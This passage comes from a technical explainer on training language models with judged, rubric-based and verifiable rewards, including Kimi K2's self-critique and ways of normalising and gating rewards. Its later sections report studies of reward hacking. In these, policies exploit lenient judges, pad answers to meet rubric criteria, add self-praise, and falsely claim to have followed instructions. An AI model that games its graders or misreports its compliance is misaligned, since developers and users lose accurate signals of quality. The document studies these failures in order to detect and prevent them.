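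The ranking must then be converted into numerical rewards, but Moonshot's description of the method doesn't explain how. Each answer's reward could be the share of comparisons it won. Under the ranking in the table, P would get 1, R 2/3, Q 1/3 and S 0. R would be above the average of 0.5, so training would reinforce its self-justification along with its advice. Alternatively, the winner could get 1 and the rest 0. The average would then be 0.25, and training would discourage Q, R and S equally.

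K2's update rule also differs from GRPO. For each prompt, Moonshot minimises the average of this quantity over the responses:

(r − r̄ − τ · log(π / π_old))²

Here r is the response's reward and r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. π is the probability the model now gives the response, and π_old is the probability it gave the response when writing it. The constant τ controls how far one update can go. The square is smallest when log(π / π_old) equals (r − r̄)/τ. If each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it won, and τ is 0.5, the update pushes the model towards making P about 2.7 times as likely as before, R 1.4 times, Q 0.7 times and S 0.4 times.

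Unlike GRPO's, K2's formula doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, but a ranking can still magnify a trivial difference. Even if the four responses were almost equally good, the critic might rank one first and another last, and rewards based on shares would then run from 1 to 0.

### How well K2 did

The finished model was strong at the kind of task Moonshot designed the method for. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses, K2 had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5%, behind Opus 4 at 59.7%. In July 2025, K2 also ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on LMSYS Arena, a website where users vote between responses without knowing which model wrote them.

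Moonshot credits its training method with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. But K2 also differed from its competitors in its architecture, original training data and training on checkable tasks, so the scores can't show how much the critic contributed. Other researchers have tested parts of the mechanism under more controlled conditions.

### Do self-graded gains survive a stronger judge?

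Self-judging can help only if a model is better at recognising good responses than at producing them. One way to create that advantage is to give the judge information that the policy doesn't have. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had one model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for each goal. They then trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to write plans, and used a frozen copy of it to grade them against the criteria.

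The grader saw the criteria and a reference plan, but the policy saw neither. For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. A plan met the criterion only if the grader found no violation. The team limited plans to 750 words because plans had kept getting longer in earlier runs. They also found that graders of this size were too lenient. Having the grader list a plan's weaknesses first made it stricter and brought its marks closer to those of larger models.

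Machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal, and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan in 31 cases and the earlier plan in 2. The plans' average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

The self-assigned scores kept rising during training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from the scores of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which made them a poor guide to when training should stop. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts never graded the later plans.

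The self-grader was wrong even about the direction of change in the plans' economy of cost and effort. Its marks for this quality improved, while Claude's got worse. The experts' judgments agreed with Claude's. They thought the trained model's plan met the requirements better in 77% of comparisons, but found it more feasible in only 36% and clearer to carry out in only 44%. Self-grading had made the plans both more thorough and more complicated, and the grader gave higher marks for the complication.

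Stronger judges are also imperfect. When a jury of three frontier models compared the plans, its agreement with the experts was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence that the self-grader misjudged feasibility is convincing mainly because Claude and the experts reached that conclusion independently.

Goel and colleagues also tried graders of different sizes with a smaller policy, and had Claude mark the results. Before training, the policy's plans met 12.0% of the criteria. Training with a grader of the policy's own size, 4 billion parameters, raised this to 21.7%. Training with the 30-billion-parameter grader raised it to 23.3%, but took twice as many steps. Removing the KL penalty raised the figure to 29.7%, and also removing the goal-specific criteria lowered it to 20.9%. In these experiments, specific criteria mattered more than a larger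 grader.

K2's critic kept changing during training, whereas Goel and colleagues' grader stayed fixed. A changing critic is harder for the policy to exploit, but it may also come to share the policy's new tendencies. As far as Moonshot's description shows, K2's critic also had no reference answer for open-ended prompts, so it had less of an information advantage.

Judges tend to favour their own responses, but K2 wrote every response it ranked, so this tendency gave none of them an advantage over the rest. The greater danger is that if K2 has learned something false, the error will probably affect both its responses and its judgments, and a response that gets the point right may lose. The critic might also favour the responses most typical of K2's style, which would make the policy less varied over time.

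### Criteria that a model writes for itself

Moonshot supplied the criteria for K2, but a model can also write criteria. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the differences between a model's answers to the same question. The model being trained writes several responses to a health question. A frozen copy of the original model merges them into one answer, without seeing the question, and turns the merged answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria. A separate judge checks each response against the criteria, and the reward is the share that the response meets. In an example about mild high blood pressure, the criteria include suggesting changes in diet and exercise, recommending a doctor and avoiding a definite diagnosis.

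The team trained three small models this way and tested them on 500 HealthBench conversations, scoring their answers against physicians' criteria that were not part of training. A single response from a trained model was at least as good as an answer merged from several of the original model's responses, and took about a ninth of the computing power to produce. Training on self-written criteria can therefore also improve a model's results on criteria written by experts.

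The models improved until their responses to the same prompt became similar. The method depends on differences between responses, because merging them can correct a mistake that only some of them make. If every response makes the same mistake, the merged answer will probably contain it too, and the criteria may then reward it.

A bad rubric can make a judge worse than no rubric at all. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained two judges from models with 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3 and Qwen3. They then tested them on pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style. The judges chose with no rubric, or with a rubric written by the model from which they had been trained. GPT-5 rated the quality of the rubrics. On 300 pairs that had at least one good and one poor rubric, the judges chose correctly this often, in per cent:

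| Rubric | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Self-written, chosen at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-written, rated good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Self-written, rated poor | 39.6 | 49.3 |

A random rubric made little difference, while a poor one pushed both judges' accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The benefit of good rubrics is harder to interpret because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better response from the worse one. A developer who doesn't yet know which response is better can't select rubrics that way.

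Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy was to train both the rubric writer and the judge on preference data. They generated 16 rubrics for each preference pair and measured which ones moved the model towards the correct choice and which moved it away. The rubric writer learned to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learned to recognise misleading ones and decide without a rubric when it found one.

Across four tests, self-written rubrics raised the Qwen3 judge's average accuracy from 74.7% to 78.5%, about the same as with rubrics from a model four times as large. The Tulu 3 judge rose from 55.0% to 58.3%, compared with 70.4% using the larger model's rubrics. Self-written rubrics seem to work much better when the model is already a competent judge, which is encouraging for a model as large as K2.

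K2's critic could similarly set a criterion aside. But Kawabata and Sugawara taught their judge when to do so with pairs that had known answers, and measured the effect. The results in *Kimi K2* don't show how often the critic did this, or whether it was right to do so.

Better machine-written criteria can improve the model being trained as well as the judge. *Rubricon* (2026) trained the same model on rubrics from two different generators. Rubrics refined over two rounds led to higher scores on physicians' HealthBench criteria at every stage measured. However, the same judge model scored responses in training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), one model both answers prompts and writes the criteria, while a smaller frozen model scores the answers. This nearly reverses K2's arrangement, in which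 the model scored answers and people supplied the criteria.

### Changes in later Kimi models

Moonshot has continued to use reinforcement learning for general tasks in later models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026). The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company extended K2's self-critique reward by using what it calls generative reward models, language models that evaluate responses in detail. They grade coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished work, as well as conversation.

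Moonshot's examples of values for these judges include helpfulness, relevance, a suitable level of detail, attractive results and strict adherence to instructions. The examples don't mention flattery, metacommentary or self-justification, but Moonshot may still penalise them.

A clearer change is that Moonshot now uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, to reduce reward hacking and keep the policy from overfitting to a single set of preferences. A bad habit that one rubric happens to reward, such as adding superfluous detail to a plan, may go unrewarded under another.

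## Combining judged and verifiable rewards

A program can check one half of the question about the sister's loan, but the other half needs a judge. To train a model to handle both, developers can mix checkable and judged prompts when training the policy, use checkable tasks to improve the judge, include program checks in a rubric, or count one reward only when a response passes another test. Moonshot describes using the first three methods for K2.

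### One policy, two kinds of prompt

In the simplest arrangement each prompt goes to its own grader. A program scores the answers to a mathematics problem, a judge scores the answers to a request for a poem, and both sets of scores update the same policy. For K2, Moonshot minimised one objective for every prompt of either kind:

L(θ) = E_x [ (1/K) · Σᵢ ( r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π_θ(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x) ) )² ]

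This is K2's update rule from the ranking example, averaged over the K responses to each prompt x and then over all the prompts. As before, r is a response's reward, r̄ is the prompt's average reward, and τ limits how far one update can go. The subscript θ stands for the policy's parameters.

The formula is the same whether a reward comes from a program or a judge, so training can mix the two kinds of prompt without changing it. But the size of the rewards matters. At the start of an update the policy has not yet changed, so the logarithm is zero and the push on each response is proportional to r − r̄. Suppose a program gives four arithmetic answers 1, 1, 0 and 0, while a judge gives four poems 0.70, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.60. Each correct answer is 0.5 above the arithmetic mean, while the best poem is 0.05 above the poem mean, so a correct answer gets ten times the push. GRPO divides r − r̄ by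 the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, which would give each correct answer an advantage of 1.00 and the best poem 1.39, so the poem would get the larger push.

K2's critic ranks responses, so its rewards may vary as widely as those from a program that checks answers, depending on how Moonshot turned ranks into numbers. Judged prompts could also supply a growing share of the updates as training continues. The policy learns nothing more from a checkable problem once it always solves it, which is why Moonshot selected problems of moderate difficulty, but a critic can keep ranking poems even when they are equally good.

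Moonshot used models rather than programs to check some of the tasks it calls verifiable. According to *Kimi K2*, a trained judge model looked for factual claims not supported by the material K2 was given. Another judge used a rubric to decide whether a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, had succeeded.

Training on one kind of prompt can change how a model responds to the other, including in length. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen responses. Longer reasoning can help in mathematics, but Moonshot found that outside reasoning tasks the benefit often doesn't justify the extra length, so it set different length limits for different types of task. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot also trained K2 to imitate some hand-picked examples so that it would not lose what it had learned from them.

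DeepSeek keeps the domains apart for longer. It trains a separate expert for each domain, first by imitation and then with GRPO, and afterwards combines the experts through on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that the experts would have given each word. DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten such experts, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. A judge's mistakes about poetry can't affect the mathematics expert's training, but the final model still has to fit all the experts' behaviors into one set of parameters.

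### Training the judge on checkable tasks

Throughout reinforcement learning, Moonshot updated K2's critic with the policy's latest responses to checkable prompts. A check had already established which of these responses were right. Moonshot gives no formula for the update, but a natural version would show the critic a right and a wrong solution and train it to prefer the right one.

Moonshot claims that this process "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data", so that progress on checkable tasks also improves the critic's judgment on tasks without checkable answers. Its evidence is the finished model's benchmark scores, which don't compare the updated critic with a frozen one, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

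It isn't obvious why practice at judging mathematics should help a critic judge tone, though some of the skills overlap. In both cases the critic has to read the whole response, compare it with the request and not be taken in by fluent writing. Updating the critic on mathematics also exposes it to the policy's recent habits. But solved problems can't correct a critic that rewards too much sympathy in a condolence letter, because the letter has no right answer. Training on mathematics might even introduce a bias. If solutions that commit to an answer are right more often than solutions that waver, the critic could come to prefer commitment everywhere, including in personal advice.

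Even within mathematics, skill at judging easily checked problems transfers imperfectly to problems that are harder to check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested a mathematical reward model on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check by program. Developers usually train such models on easily checked problems. With a lenient threshold, the model accepted 92% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones. With a strict threshold, it accepted 62% and 18%. Judging tone is much less like checkable mathematics than these problems are.

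*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by a team at Huawei, has a more encouraging result on a different question, whether a small judge can learn to agree with stronger ones. The team used reinforcement learning to train a judge for responses to questions about images. They trained it directly on criteria that need judgment, using the median verdict of several frontier models as the answer key. Its accuracy on those criteria rose from 77.0% to 93.1%, though supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought it to 91.4%.

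One could test Moonshot's claim directly by updating one critic on mathematics and code, freezing another, and comparing how often each critic's judgments of tone match people's.

### Program checks inside a rubric

A rubric can also mix both kinds of criteria. If the user asks for advice about the loan in under 150 words, a program can count the words while a judge decides whether the advice is good. Moonshot built K2's instruction-following rewards this way, using code to check requirements such as length and a judge to assess those that need interpretation.

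Moonshot added what it calls a hack-check layer, which looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For example, a 210-word response might end with "All in under 150 words, as you asked." That claim wouldn't change the word counter's result. The risk is greater for an instruction such as "don't sound judgmental", because the judge has nothing to count and might give a response credit for saying it is tactful.

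The Huawei team applies the same division to every criterion. The model that drafts the rubric tags each criterion as checkable or not. For a checkable one, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a position in an image, and a program compares it with the reference. The extractor never sees the reference, because it might copy the correct value from there instead of finding it in the response. A judge scores the remaining criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. The team forbids turning a complicated judgment into a true-or-false value for the program to check, since the program would only be confirming the extractor's opinion. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data were checkable.

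To see whether this made the grading harder to fool, the team built 1,000 defective responses, 250 of each of four kinds. These are the rates at which defective responses got credit they didn't deserve, in per cent:

| Grading method | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program check, reference hidden | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
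| Program check, reference visible | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program check | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All three methods were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no reason to prefer one. The differences in the table are modest, but a policy can learn to exploit such a weakness thousands of times.

The program check also relies on a model to extract values from the response, and that model can be fooled. Responses written to deceive the grader got undeserved credit more often on the checkable criteria (21.4%) than on the judged ones (13.7%). The criteria differ, so this doesn't show that judging is safer. But it does suggest that the extractor is the weak point, since a program can compare two values correctly and still give undeserved credit if one of them wasn't in the response.

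Programs can also reject good answers. Tao and colleagues tested three checkers on the 750 hard-to-check answers. The strictest accepted only 10% of the correct ones, while the best accepted 68% and no wrong ones. In the loan example, a strict comparison with $6,749.18 would fail a response that sensibly rounds to $6,750.

*RubricSearch* (2026), which trains a model to search for information in text and images, uses a program to accept answers but not to reject them. An answer that exactly matches the reference gets full credit. Otherwise, a scoring model estimates the probability that the answer meets each criterion, and if any estimate falls between 0.3 and 0.7, a language model judges all the criteria again. A correct answer in unexpected wording can therefore still earn credit, and the more expensive language model judges only the doubtful cases.

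The Huawei team compared models trained on its mixed rubrics with models trained on the final answer alone. Averaged over 15 tests of visual reasoning, the rubric-trained models scored higher with each of three training sets: 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. The starting model scored 73.5. For both methods, the team reported the saved version that did best on these same tests, which probably inflates both sets of scores. The rubric method also changed how scores were combined, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the program checks contributed.

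In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues report larger gains over training with verifiable rewards, from 5.4% in physics to 8.4% in chemistry. Their rubrics also guided the model towards better solutions during training, so the gains don't come from the reward alone.

### Adding rewards for the same response

When several graders score one response, developers usually add up the scores and let GRPO normalise the total. This can give one grader far more influence than the developer intended. Suppose a program checks the sum in each response to the loan question, scoring it 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and a judge rates the advice from 1 to 10. The last two columns show the advantages when GRPO normalises the total, and when each reward is normalised separately before the two are added.

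| Response | Check | Judge | Total normalised | Separately normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sum, thin advice | 1 | 4 | −0.90 | −0.07 |
| Right sum, sound advice | 1 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Wrong sum, eloquent advice | 0 | 9 | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| Wrong sum, vague advice | 0 | 5 | −0.90 | −1.53 |

The judge's scores vary by five points and the program's by one, so the total depends mostly on the judge's score. Training most strongly encourages the eloquent response with the wrong sum, and it discourages one response with the right sum as much as the worst of the four. Dividing the judge's scores by ten only changes their units, but it would reverse the imbalance, giving both right answers positive advantages and both wrong answers negative ones.

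Normalising the check and judge scores separately gives them equal influence, whatever their units. The response with the right sum and sound advice comes first. The eloquent response is still encouraged, because at equal weight its very good advice outweighs its wrong sum. A developer who cares more about the sum can double the weight of the check, which lowers the eloquent response to −0.40.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed this method at Nvidia and describe it in *GDPO*. After adding the separately normalised rewards, they rescale the result across the whole batch of prompts so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. They also point out another weakness of normalising the total, as GRPO does. If there are two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response fails both tests, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other passes one test or both. With separate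 normalisation, the advantages are twice as large when it passes both.

They tested the method on a task in which a small model had to call software tools correctly and in a required format. Compared with GRPO, separate normalisation raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the spread, a step K2's objective also omits. Accuracy was 29.3%, but correct formatting was 0%. The reward for correctness ran from −3 to 3 and the one for format only from 0 to 1, so differences in format probably had too little influence. Programs computed all the rewards in these experiments. A judge's scores are noisier, and separate normalisation would also enlarge differences that are mostly noise.

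Normalising the total reward can make a developer's weights irrelevant. If all four responses get the sum wrong, the check no longer distinguishes them, and GRPO rescales the judge's scores to the same spread whether their weight is 1 or 0.01. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case in which a small extra reward for prediction dominated when every attempt at a task had failed. Training collapsed at every weight tried, over a tenfold range.

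*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem with conflicting rewards. If responses that score high on one reward score low on the other, their totals are nearly equal, and dividing by the small spread in totals turns noise into large advantages.

Normalising each reward separately solves these problems of scale, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between what the graders reward. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalisation is still a form of weighting, so conflicting preferences still push the policy towards different behaviours. If a judge gives higher scores to long explanations and a program penalises length, someone still has to decide which score should count for more.

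### Letting one reward depend on another

A gate settles such a conflict by giving one requirement priority. If the judge's score counts only when the sum is right, the four totals in the example become 5, 7, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 0.65, 1.30, −0.97 and −0.97. A high score from the judge can no longer make up for a wrong sum. But the two responses with wrong sums now get the same total, so the policy learns nothing from the difference in their advice.

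Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to earn than another, making it conditional on the other worked better than reducing its weight. They trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models quickly learned to be brief, but their accuracy dropped at first. Reducing the weight on length to three quarters or half made little difference. The team then added a gate, which rewarded brevity only in correct answers. With separate normalisation, the gate raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before this training, the model had scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses had been too long.

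A gate can also leave some room for differences among wrong answers. Tao and colleagues let a program divide the responses into right and wrong, then used a reward model to rank them within each group. With one of their settings, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no wrong answer can overtake a right one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 easily checked problems and compared the combination with each reward alone, in per cent:

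| Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Program only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Both | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones, probably because a program gives no guidance on problems that the policy always fails. A reward model ten times as large did not clearly improve results. When the training problems were hard to check, training with the program alone left the model with a slightly lower score on the easily checked tests than before reinforcement learning (47.4% against 48.2%), while training with both the program and the reward model raised the score to 56.8%. These experiments covered only mathematics, and the reward model had no written rubric.

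*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) uses written principles to judge each step of a task and an exact match to grade the final answer. Adding the two rewards together made training severely unstable. The paper fixes this by making the step rewards zero or negative when the final answer is wrong, and zero or positive when it is right.

#### A rubric as the gate

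In these examples, a program acts as a check on a softer reward. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric as the check instead. Its main reward measures how probable the model finds a reference answer after reasoning about the prompt, and involves neither a program nor a judge. Words whose probability depends strongly on the reasoning count for more.

This reward can rank responses that are all bad. One task was to revise paragraphs of scientific papers after reading reviewers' comments, and some models trained on the reward alone stopped making any changes, because leaving the paragraph unchanged kept the reward high.

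The team therefore had the starting model write a few yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and used a prompt's responses in an update only if the group passed two tests. At least one response had to meet each criterion, and every response in the top quarter by reward had to meet at least 60% of the criteria. If a group failed, its responses were discarded but the prompt stayed in the training set, so the policy could generate new responses to it later. An accepted group can still contain a bad response, but the responses that training reinforces most have to be acceptable.

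Xu and colleagues also tried adding a rubric score to the main reward, putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally. The percentages below show how often judges preferred each trained model's answers to those of the starting model, Qwen3-14B. The medical questions come from the dataset Gunjal and colleagues assembled.

| Reward | Paper revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
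| Rubric score only | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| Main reward only | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Both added together | 54.6 | 52.1 |
| Main reward with rubric gate | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| The same, trained only on the most informative prompts | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Adding the two rewards together worked worse than using either one alone, and the model again stopped making changes when revising papers. A graded rubric gave unrevised paragraphs a lower score but still let them influence training, whereas the gate excluded them when all responses to a prompt were that poor.

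The gate may not explain the whole difference between the two versions. Xu and colleagues say both used the same rubrics, but they describe the added score as using graded criteria written by GPT-5, while the gate used yes-or-no criteria from the model itself. Results on new prompts are better evidence that the policy learned from the gate. The share of criteria that responses met rose from 46% to 81% on paper revision and from 52% to 78% on medical questions, even though the rubric never added points to the reward.

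The method needs a reference answer for every prompt, so developers can't use it for much of the creative writing that led them to adopt judged rewards.

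## How models exploit judges and rubrics

However developers combine rewards, a judged reward depends on the judge's verdicts and the criteria it applies, and a policy can exploit faults in either. Suppose the rubric for the question about the sister's loan gives 3 points for discussing whether the user could bear to lose the money. If a response only remarks that lending to family can be stressful and the judge awards the points, the judge has made a mistake that a better judge might have avoided.

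If the rubric has no criterion against unsupported claims, the response that promises full repayment ranks first, as in the scoring example with its negative criterion removed. A better judge wouldn't change that ranking. A rubric can also reward a confident attempt at an impossible task.

When a model exploits the judge's errors or gaps in the rubric, its reward rises, so either fault looks like progress in a training log. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, designed experiments to tell the two apart. They had stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same responses to find the judge's errors. They also had strong judges compare responses, first using the rubric and then without it, to find gaps in the rubric.

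### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that is much more expensive to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, provided the reference verdicts. On responses from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

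Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then worked out what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

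By the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel found that the policy's responses did not meet most of the criteria they were newly earning credit for. This is far above the weak judge's ordinary error rate. On the untrained model's medical responses, only about 10% of the judge's verdicts credited something the panel's majority rejected. Training raises the rate because it reinforces responses that earn credit by mistake as much as those that deserve it, so the policy produces more of the responses that the judge gets wrong. A developer who measures a judge's accuracy before training will therefore underestimate how often it errs during training.

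Exploitation also occurred in larger policies. In medicine, the exploitation rate for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Exploitation also appeared on HealthBench, which the team graded with a different judge. The weak-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

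The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. The weak judge scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the contrast between the two judges is better supported.

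To see how the judges went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 errors in one sentence, and sorted the descriptions into three types. The loan question can illustrate them:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the response meets only some of them. It gives the sum owed, for example, when the criterion asks for the sum and an explanation of compounding.
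- **Implied content (35%).** The judge credits something the response never states. It reads "be careful with family loans" as a suggestion to put the terms in writing.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of a specific claim. A paragraph about interest rates earns the points for stating that she would owe $6,749.18.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Telling a judge to be strict may not be enough to prevent these errors. The judges' instructions already said to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, but the most common error was accepting a response that had only one of two required elements. Rubric writers could prevent this error by splitting such criteria into separate items.

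### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each check, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The team then calculates how probable the policy finds those same responses with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds them when it sees only the user's prompt:

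gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. If the two averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3, so hiding the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less probable. As the gap moves towards zero, the policy becomes more likely to produce the text it would write to satisfy the rubric, even when the rubric is hidden.

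The model's rubric-guided responses work as a yardstick because the model was already good at following a rubric it could see. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model's ordinary responses become more like its rubric-guided ones while it is learning to meet the criteria, but stop doing so when it starts exploiting the judge.

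In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so a developer watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop training sooner.

The gap can't show what a rubric omits, though, because the rubric-guided responses miss the same things. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept improving through the last checkpoint, but the policy at that checkpoint had a different problem.

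### Better rubric scores, worse responses

Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its responses with the original model's. When the panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

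| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They covered more and were worse in every other respect.

To explain this result, the team classified 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while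 the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The share of these criteria satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

For a given prompt, responses that met more presence-based criteria were longer, made more factual claims and contained more false ones. But the proportion of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many of these criteria a response met, so the additional errors seem to come mainly from the policy making more claims.

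The scale for factual correctness runs from 7 for no errors to 1 for five or more, so a response three times as long will usually score lower even if its claims are just as reliable. The judges also had instructions to prefer a short, accurate response to a long list with several mistakes. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a panel with other instructions might have favoured the original model by a smaller margin.

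The study has other limits. AI models supplied all the preferences in this comparison, and they may share faults with the judges under study. The team trained only one model per configuration, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the results. The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational, because every policy was trained on rubrics with the same imbalance.

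Later experiments have repeated the reversal in medicine but not in every field. Ryu and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with a different judge, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's only 3.1% of the time. They used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for the comparison, so their result doesn't show how much those instructions affect the outcome. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports results from four fields. When judging medical responses without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, in 94%. In science, the two judges disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the original model in 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. In creative writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. This evidence strongly supports the claim that rubric training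 makes responses worse for medical advice, leaves it doubtful for science, and contradicts it for creative writing.

### Responses that vouch for themselves

A policy can gain points by padding its responses to cover more criteria, or by writing whatever makes a judge more generous. Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has found. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced biases one at a time. An ordinary judge scored each response against the rubric. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature, and the reward rose by 0.5 if the feature was present. The researchers used the ordinary judge's score, without the bonus, to measure quality.

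The four features were particular words, phrases wishing the user well, praise of the response itself and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two kinds of task, and noted the training step at which the feature had become common in high-scoring responses and the total reward had pulled away from the ordinary score:

| Planted preference | Following instructions | Health advice |
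|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Good wishes | not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Fixed format | 301 | not exploited |

How soon the policy learned to exploit a feature depended on how often that feature already appeared in good responses. Early in training, responses with good wishes or the favoured words succeeded about as often as others, so these features spread along with the skills the policy was learning. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and the policy took several times as long to learn that it increased the reward. Changing the size of the bonus did not change the order in which the policy learned to exploit the features.

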